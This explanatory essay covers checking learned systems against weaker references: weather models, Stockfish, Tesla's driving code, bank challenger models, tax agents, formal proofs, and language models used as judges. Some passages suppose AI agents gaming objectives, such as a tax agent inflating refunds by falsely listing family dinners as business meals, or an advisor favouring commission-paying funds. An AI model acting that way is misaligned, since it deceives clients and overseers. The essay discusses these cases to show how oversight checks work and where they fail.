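Weather forecasting is probably the best place to watch a learned system overtake its reference. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) run learned and physics-based models side by side, and they can settle most disagreements between the models within days by checking the actual weather. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. Scientists tune some of its approximations to past weather, so it isn't a perfect example of a non-learned reference, but people wrote its core equations.

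ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In February 2025 the centre added a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and in July an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned models' errors are typically 5–15% smaller in the medium range, roughly the next two weeks. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, worth half a day to a day of extra warning. The AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS, but tends to make the storms too weak, so its errors in intensity are generally larger.

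ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*, the new AIFS forecasts ocean waves substantially better than the upgraded IFS. In Ruggieri's (2026) *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*, Peter Dueben, ECMWF's head of Earth system modelling, also describes learned models as ahead in the medium range. Haiden (2026) finds that outside the tropics the AIFS ensemble typically makes 10–20% fewer large errors in five-day winter temperature forecasts, but that it isn't always better over Europe. Snell's (2026) *AIFS-SUBS* explains that ECMWF's learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead are still experimental.

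NOAA put its own learned models into operation in December 2025. Like ECMWF, NOAA (2025) found that its learned models predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models did, but intensity somewhat worse. So engineers need to work out which model is usually wrong for each kind of output. When the two forecasts differ, the physics-based model is probably wrong about where a cyclone will go, and the learned model is probably wrong about how strong it will be.

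The weaker model can still add information. In NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the learned ensemble gives useful forecasts about a day further ahead than the physics-based one, but a combination of the two does better than either.

### Record-breaking weather

We might expect physics-based forecasts to keep their advantage in weather that has never happened before. A network learns from a few decades of past weather, but the equations of motion still hold when a temperature passes the old record.

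*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which a place on land broke its record for heat, cold or wind. The study compared three learned models with the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. The learned models were mostly better on ordinary weather, but the IFS had smaller errors on the records at nearly every forecast range. The learned models underestimated records more when the old record was broken by a larger margin. They tended to be wrong on the same events, so a second learned model would have been a poor check on the first. Zhang and colleagues recommended continuing to run both kinds of model.

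Two studies from October 2026 challenge part of this conclusion on the grounds that the learned models in the test were trained to predict an average. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 38°C and a 10% chance of reaching 43°C. The average is 38.5°C, so a network trained to minimise squared error should forecast 38.5. If 43 then occurs, the forecast is 4.5 degrees too low, even though it was the best estimate of the average. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 43. A test that includes only the days when records fell counts those forecasts as successes when they are right but leaves out the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and repeated their test on cases where both models had forecast a record, with similar results.

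Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided averages in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by comparing ensemble forecasts of heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the two learned ensembles scored 24% and 21% better than the IFS ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would fall. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the forecast range, were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction lowered the IFS figure to 9–16%, but its overall scores on records stayed below those of the learned ensembles. Engineers could improve a weak reference this way with little effort, but the correction is fitted to past data, so the corrected reference is no longer purely hand-written.

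In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble. All four beat it on heat and cold records at every forecast range from two to ten days. Three also beat it on wind records, but the fourth did worse. For one model, about 99% of the advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. When heat records were broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the IFS's. A hospital preparing for a heatwave may care more about accuracy in those cases than about false alarms.

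*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) helps explain the conflict. Physics-based models tend to do better on scores that count only the extreme events that occurred, while learned models tend to do better on scores that penalise false alarms more than misses. The two kinds of model contain similar amounts of information. We can no longer safely assume that physics-based models do better on all records. The evidence now favours learned ensembles for heat and is less settled for wind.

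### Physics-based data on both sides

The winner also depends on which estimate of past weather the researchers treat as true. Forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere, so they combine observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model to get an estimate called an analysis. ECMWF produces one every day to start its forecasts, and has also produced a consistent series of analyses for past decades, called ERA5.

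For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that one learned model forecast temperature two days ahead better than the IFS when scored against ERA5, but its error was 58% larger than the IFS's when scored against the operational analysis. Learned models pick up the peculiarities of the analysis they train on. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where their two learned ensembles still predicted heat records 7–19% better than the IFS.

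Because of this dependence, comparing the AIFS with the IFS tests how well each one predicts the weather's development, but is a weak test of whether either has today's weather right. The AIFS learned from ERA5 and the operational analysis, and Magnusson lists their quality as a limit on its skill. Each new AIFS forecast also starts from an analysis that the IFS helped to produce. If faulty satellite readings or an error in the physics distort that analysis, both models start from the same wrong state and may produce the same wrong forecast.

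It also means ECMWF can't switch off the IFS, because the AIFS would have nothing to start from. The centre is still investing in the physics-based record. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a successor to ERA5, with the first data due towards the end of 2027.

A newer kind of learned model may remove most of this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone and makes each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. So far it uses only a limited subset of the available observations. If it works well, it would be more independent of the IFS, though the two would still share observations and the software that prepares them. Comparing them would then be more informative, but one of the main reasons to fund the physics-based model would be gone, because the learned system would no longer need it.

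### Stockfish removes its hand-written evaluation

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, faced the same choice and dropped the reference. Stockfish searches through possible moves and scores how good each resulting position is. Experts originally wrote the scoring formula by hand, using chess concepts. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could also score positions. At first they kept both, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains. The network had learned from the scores of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. Those scores probably came from the hand-written formula at first, so here too the learned system surpassed a program that had helped to train it.

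*SF wiki exploration* puts the hand-written version about 250 Elo points behind. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap of that size means that the stronger player should score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-250/400}} \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of the available points, counting a draw as half. The developers kept the old evaluation unchanged for five releases, hoping that it would give them ideas for improving the network or the search. It didn't. In July 2023 they removed it, which cut roughly a quarter of the code, according to their note in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Version 16.1 was the first release without it, and Stockfish measured a gain of up to 27 Elo points over the previous release, though that release also included a better network.

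Removing the old evaluation made it only slightly harder to catch errors or a wrong objective, because developers can still test a new version of Stockfish by playing thousands of games against the previous one. These games measure the goal directly, since the goal is to win, and a network that misjudged positions badly would lose. The rules for legal moves are also still hand-written.

The developers lost a formula in which someone could look up why a position scored well. Users in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) disagreed about its value. One thought its terms corresponded to principles that human players learn, while another had never considered its play human-like. The formula is still available in old versions. It will stay as accurate as it ever was because the rules of chess don't change, whereas an insulin rule that nobody had updated for ten years would be much less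 useful.

### Tesla replaces its driving code

Tesla made a similar change in a task where success is much harder to measure. In the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which it released more widely in early 2024, the company said a single neural network had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla already used neural networks to recognise objects, so the hand-written code mainly determined how the car responded to them. Nvidia, by contrast, kept a classical system beside its end-to-end model.

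Hand-written driving code contains decisions about how a car should behave, so it is more useful as a check than a chess formula. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, and a network trained on their driving may learn to do the same. If the old code requires a full stop, a comparison would flag every rolling stop, even if the network drives better overall. Tesla didn't say in the notes whether its engineers still run the old code internally.

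They wouldn't need all 300,000 lines to catch rolling stops. A short program that checks the car's speed at each stop sign would be enough, as long as something detects the sign reliably. When a company retires a large reference, it could keep the few rules that state what it wants and drop the code that tries to drive well.

### The cost of keeping a weaker reference

Computing can be a large part of the cost. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one 16-day forecast from NOAA's learned model used 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs. Running both therefore takes more than 300 times as much computing as running the learned model alone. The dosing rule needs almost no computing, but someone still has to update its settings, adapt it when the pump's software changes and review its alarms.

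The reference's assumptions also go out of date. A driving program written before electric scooters became common may have no sensible rule for them, and it will disagree with a good learned system whenever a scooter appears. The people who wrote the reference leave, and new staff have little reason to study a program that no longer controls anything. Eventually an alarm sounds and nobody can tell which program is wrong. A team could delay this by saving a set of worked cases with known answers and asking someone to explain a few real disagreements every month. This would be easy for a one-line rule but a serious commitment for something like the IFS.

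### Uses for a weaker reference

Even a fairly inaccurate reference can catch gross errors. A dosing rule that is often wrong by a unit can still block a dose of 15 units for someone who needs 2. Engineers would widen the tolerance from half a unit to perhaps 5 units, which would remove most false alarms, but the check would then miss small, steady errors. According to Magnusson, ECMWF's learned ensemble has sometimes forecast snow that wasn't there. A physics-based forecast that is wrong by 2 degrees could still rule out snow at 15°C.

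A weaker reference can also take over when the learned system crashes or loses its inputs. If this happens 1% of the time, the error rates from the table give a combined rate of 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 4%, or about 0.54%, only slightly above the learned system's 0.5%. The rate stays low because the reference takes over only when there is no learned output, not whenever the two disagree.

The reference's third use is as a fixed point for measuring change. Weather is easier to forecast in some years than in others, so a model's errors can shrink even if the model hasn't improved. Haiden and Chevallier therefore measure the IFS ensemble against forecasts from the older, frozen version of the model used to produce ERA5. Suppose a model's average error falls from 2.0 to 1.8 degrees in a year, while the frozen model's falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Both errors have fallen by 10%, so the weather was probably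 easier to forecast and the model probably hasn't improved.

The same method could help explain why the AIFS and several other learned models had become slightly less skilful over the 12 months before October 2025, a decline noted that month by ECMWF's advisory committee. If the frozen model's errors rose by as much, the weather was probably harder to forecast. If they didn't, the learned models may be losing skill as the weather becomes less like their training data.

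Engineers may need two copies of the reference, because one used as a fixed point must not change, while one used to judge individual outputs has to be kept up to date. For the insulin pump, a clinician would update the settings in one copy whenever the wearer's needs changed, and the other copy would never change.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. They often compare the model in use with an alternative, called a challenger or benchmark model. Supervisors in Britain and the United States encourage this, some more firmly than others.

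In *Model risk management principles for banks*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in Britain, asks them to test a model against available challengers "where practicable". A challenger can implement the same theory differently or use a different theory. When banks rate a model's risk, they should consider how much of this testing they have done, and they should keep comparing the model's estimates with alternatives once it is in use. The PRA also expects banks to keep records of retired models and notes that a retired model can serve as a challenger. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes an April 2026 amendment that applies these principles to stress-testing models at banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

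The PRA doesn't require the challenger to be hand-written. Even a traditional credit scorecard usually has weights fitted to past loans, so it may share errors with a neural network trained on the same records. For instance, those records would lack repayment data for people the bank turned away, so both models could easily give the same wrong score to a similar applicant.

American supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies suggest benchmarking a model against others as one way to assess its design, and say this may be more practical than examining its theory. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

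The agencies' definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a simple hand-written reference may not count as a model. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly. If a bank replaced its credit model with an AI agent, the guidance, including its suggestion about benchmarks, would no longer apply, though the agencies would still expect the bank to choose suitable controls.

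## Tasks that no hand-written program can do

Insulin dosing, chess and weather forecasting have hand-written programs that do the whole job, even if a learned system now does it better. Nobody has written such a program for drafting a letter, advising a client, choosing a research question or running an office project for a week, and people now give all of these tasks to language models. Engineers can check parts of this work with hand-written code, but the parts they can't check tend to be the ones that need judgement, where a wrong objective could do a lot of harm.

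### Why open-ended tasks have no full reference

A reference needs a specification, and for most open-ended tasks nobody can write a complete one. Everything the dosing rule uses can be listed in a few terms, but a tenant who asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord can't list everything they want from it. The letter should be firm without making threats the tenant couldn't carry out, and it should mention the broken boiler but perhaps not last month's late rent. Many of these preferences occur to the tenant only on reading a draft.

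Open-ended tasks also have many acceptable outputs. Two good letters may share almost no sentences. A letter that matches the reference word for word except for a missing "not" can be ruined by that omission, so no tolerance for differences in wording would separate good letters from bad ones.

Long agent tasks make comparison with a reference even harder. If an agent takes 20 steps and has three acceptable choices at each, it has 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, acceptable ways to do the job, and a reference would follow only one. Once the two programs make different choices, they are in different situations. If the agent has emailed a supplier and the reference would have telephoned, their next steps aren't comparable.

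A hand-written program that judged legal advice would need rules for interpreting the contract, applying the law and identifying what the client wants. If engineers could write those rules, they would have much less need for a language model.

### How much of a tax return a reference covers

Tax returns mix exact rules with judgement, so a hand-written program can cover only part of the job. Suppose an agent prepares the US tax return of an unmarried surgeon who earns $550,000 and also does some consulting.

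The arithmetic has an exact reference. For example, the 2025 forms limit how much state and local tax she can deduct:

$$\text{limit} = \max\big(10{,}000,\ 40{,}000 - 0.3 \times \max(0,\ \text{income} - 500{,}000)\big)$$

Her limit is 40,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = $25,000. If she paid $32,000, she can deduct $25,000, and any other figure is wrong. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set of test returns for language models, therefore counts a return as correct only if every line it checks matches exactly. It also reports a looser score that allows $5 either way.

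The rules about what goes on the form have only a partial reference. A program can add up the surgeon's business expenses and apply the limits, but somebody has to tell it which dinners were business meals. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,847 boxes on 26 tax forms. Of these, 1,021 hold information that the taxpayer supplies, so a program can calculate only the other 826, or 45%. Engineers can check some of the supplied figures another way, such as by matching wages with the employer's statement, but they have no similar check for the dinners.

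No hand-written program can serve as a reference for advice. The surgeon may ask whether to sell some shares now or wait until next year. A program can calculate the tax for each year if someone predicts her income, but it can't determine whether she would rather have the money now to buy a house.

Suppose the agent's developers rewarded it for large refunds. It could increase the refund by entering family dinners as business meals and then do all the arithmetic correctly. The reference would start from the same false entries, so its results would match the agent's in every calculated box.

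The exact part used to be expensive to write. According to Han and colleagues, the US tax authority's filing program cost $16 million and took more than two years. Han and colleagues had language models write such a program instead. A model turned the instructions for each box on the tax form into a function in Lean, the language that Amazon's Cedar team used for its formal model. They ran the functions on example returns with known answers and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value, repeating this until all the values matched.

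They then tested the program on returns written by accountants that the model had never seen. When OpenAI's GPT-6 calculated the 2025 returns directly, it got 38% of them completely right, or 66% with web search. The program it wrote got all of them right. Even the program's first draft scored 95%, so the model was much better at writing down the rules than at applying them to each return itself.

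This program would make a good reference, but a perfect score doesn't mean it has no faults, because the test returns exercised only 73% of the branches in the code. In another check, the researchers compared one model's functions for 50 boxes with the versions they were treating as correct. They proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the seven errors were in the model's functions, and the other was in a version treated as correct, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

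Forms are also the easy part of tax law. Han and colleagues chose them partly because they need much less legal interpretation than statutes. AI can greatly reduce the work of writing references for tasks with written instructions, but this doesn't help with the dinners or the shares.

### Fixed limits and invariants

An invariant is a condition that every acceptable output must meet, such as a fixed limit on its size. Engineers can check it without knowing the right output.

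In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) took several such conditions from official tax guidance and tested OpenTaxSolver, a free hand-written tax program, against them without working out anybody's correct tax bill. Two of the conditions concerned a tax credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, married couples who filed jointly could claim it only if their income was $56,844 or less, and married people who filed separately couldn't claim it. The program's 2020 version failed every test of the income rule and most tests of the filing rule.

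Such conditions go out of date. In 2021 people who filed separately became eligible, so the 2020 check would have raised false alarms. A full reference has the same problem on a larger scale. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) cites this kind of testing as evidence that the developers of an open-source tax program had not updated it correctly for new legislation.

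Engineers might block an agent that pays a company's bills from making any payment over $1,000 without a person's approval. This works whatever the agent's objective is, so nobody has to guess it first. But the agent could still make nine payments of $990, or send $400 to the wrong person. A weekly cap on total payments would limit the damage from many small payments, but wouldn't catch the misdirected one. A program can also check that every case cited in a legal memo exists, but not that the case supports the argument.

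### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs the same program on an input and on a changed copy of that input, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. This is another way to deal with the oracle problem. Someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but the program should give the same answer for 1.3 + 2π.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 relations of this kind for the 2020 tax year. They give a simple example about age:

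$$x \equiv_{\text{age}} y \ \text{ and }\ \text{age}(x) \ge \text{age}(y) \ \Rightarrow\ F(x) \ge F(y)$$

Here *x* and *y* are two taxpayers who differ only in age, and *F* is the refund the program calculates. Being older should never reduce the refund. If a program gives $1,200 at age 60 and $900 at age 70, at least one figure is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of random pairs. Besides the missing eligibility rules, they found errors when refunds were very close to zero, and faults in rare cases after an update added a new option for users.

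A metamorphic test misses any error that affects both runs equally. A program that added $300 to every refund, or set every refund to zero, would pass the age test.

These tests can sometimes reveal a wrong objective even where no reference exists. Suppose an agent that gives investment advice recommends fund A over fund B, and fund A pays a commission to the agent's owner. Engineers can swap the commissions, leave everything else the same and ask again. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so they should run both versions many times. If the agent recommends fund A in 80 of 100 runs before the swap and 40 of 100 after it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers can then conclude that the commission is influencing the advice, even if they don't know which fund is better for the client.

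However, somebody has to suspect the commission to run this test. An agent that had learned in training to favour fund A by name would pass, because the swap wouldn't affect it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In Sha's sorting example, a single pass through a list shows whether it is in order. For these tasks, a short hand-written checker can verify work that no hand-written program could do.

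One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its language model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages.

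Nobody had to read the whole proof to find out whether it was valid, because Lean has a small core program, called a kernel, that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Volunteers also ran several other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. This applies N-version programming to the checker, so a false proof would have to get past every kernel. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independent kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error.

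A kernel confirms that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. It can't confirm that this was the right theorem to state. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore certifies four things separately:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
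4. The proof is valid.

Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions along these lines eight days before the proof appeared.

Software can check everything on this list except whether the statement has the right meaning. For that, specialists read the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes the project in which people wrote the formal statement, before the proof existed. The statement says that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at negative even integers. To make sure that Alpöge's code hadn't altered the statement, volunteers copied the original into a separate file and used two tools to confirm that his theorem matched it.

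A mistake in the statement could have made the result worthless. If the definition had covered only zeros with a real part of at least 1, the hypothesis would have been vacuously true, because the function has no zeros there. Mathlib already contains a proof of that fact, so every kernel would accept a short proof of this version.

Even a correct statement can be narrower than people assume. OpenAI has a Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem by showing that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity. Both statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, and without one a fluid at rest would stay at rest. Someone who heard only that AI had solved the problem might wrongly assume that the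 proof also covers fluids with no outside force.

Engineers who want to prove that an AI system is safe have a harder task than the mathematicians, who had agreed for over a century on what they wanted to prove. If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, the statement may be too weak. For example, the model could prove that an insulin pump never exceeds the maximum for a single dose, when the danger comes from giving twelve doses an hour. For a letter or a piece of investment advice, nobody knows what theorem to state.

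A checked proof also doesn't explain itself. Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from beginning to end.

### Recovering a program from a trained network

If nobody can write a reference from scratch, it may be possible to extract one from the network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did this for part of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in pictures. Some of its neurons respond to curves at particular angles. The researchers worked out from the network's weights how it detects these curves, then built a small network whose weights they set by hand. The curve neurons in the new network responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and angles. But detecting curves is only one early step in recognising an object.

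Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for much smaller networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before:

1. Train the smallest network that does the task without error.
2. Simplify its weights without making it less accurate.
3. Group its memory states into clusters, and treat each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
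4. Search for the simplest formulas that describe how the states change, and write them as a Python program.

After a network had learned to add binary numbers, its memory states formed four clusters, which represented two bits, the output digit and the digit carried to the next column. The program recovered from the network adds the way children learn to at school. For example, if both digits in a column are 1 and nothing has been carried, it outputs 0 and carries 1. The researchers proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

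MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed, for example, when a network stored information as continuous values that didn't fall into clusters. The researchers had excluded any task that the network couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate would probably be lower on networks that perform their tasks imperfectly.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They translated each network into a program, then removed every part that had little effect on the output. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a text, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

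The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks for which the researchers could train a network to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. It also worked for 9 of 14 such networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. It failed on every network that couldn't handle longer inputs, which is unfortunate because engineers would most like to inspect the networks that have learned unreliable shortcuts.

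Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. In a safety check, all the harmful behaviour could fall in the remaining 10%. They also doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of the model may be readable. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a specially designed network, the Discrete Transformer, so its method doesn't help with models that companies already use.

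A program extracted from a network would be a poor reference to run beside that network, because it copies the network's mistakes, but it is useful to read. If someone extracted a program from an insulin controller and found the price of insulin in the formula, they would have strong evidence of a wrong objective without having to see the controller disagree with a reference. So far, researchers can extract such programs only from networks far smaller than the ones that write letters or prepare tax returns.

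### A second learned model as the reference

A second language model can assess almost anything the first one produces, including a letter, a deduction or the log of a week-long agent task. But it has trained parameters, so it isn't a reference in the sense used so far, and its errors may not be independent of the first model's.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the set covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In the set covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

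The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. The comparison misses an error when the second model is also wrong and gives the same answer:

$$\text{share of errors missed} = P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, comparing them misses 30% of the first model's errors, versus 17% if their wrong answers matched only by chance.

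More recent results are no better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That rate would raise the share of missed errors in this example to 44%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. As with the votes among AI-written programs, adding weaker models to a strong one made the result worse.

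Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, though probably not figures as high as 87%.

Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys because events decide who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

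$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people are worth about 2.1 independent ones. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't credit their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A learned reference can therefore become less accurate than the system it checks, just as a hand-written one can. The learned reference is also harder to correct,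 because nobody can look up the term that caused the error.

Using both kinds of check makes sense for the tax agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors, spread evenly over the boxes on the forms. A correct tax program would find the 45 or so in calculated boxes and none of the others. A second model that misses 30% of errors in every kind of box would find 70. Together they would find the 45 plus 70% of the remaining 55, or about 83.

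That estimate is too optimistic if the errors come from a wrong objective. An agent whose objective is larger refunds would put its false entries in the boxes that the program can't calculate, where only the second model could catch them. If both models learned from ratings by people who liked large refunds, the second model might approve the same family dinners. It would probably do better with receipts and calendars that the first model hadn't used. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model against known answers. For tax returns, that would mean having an accountant review a sample, including entries on which both models agreed.
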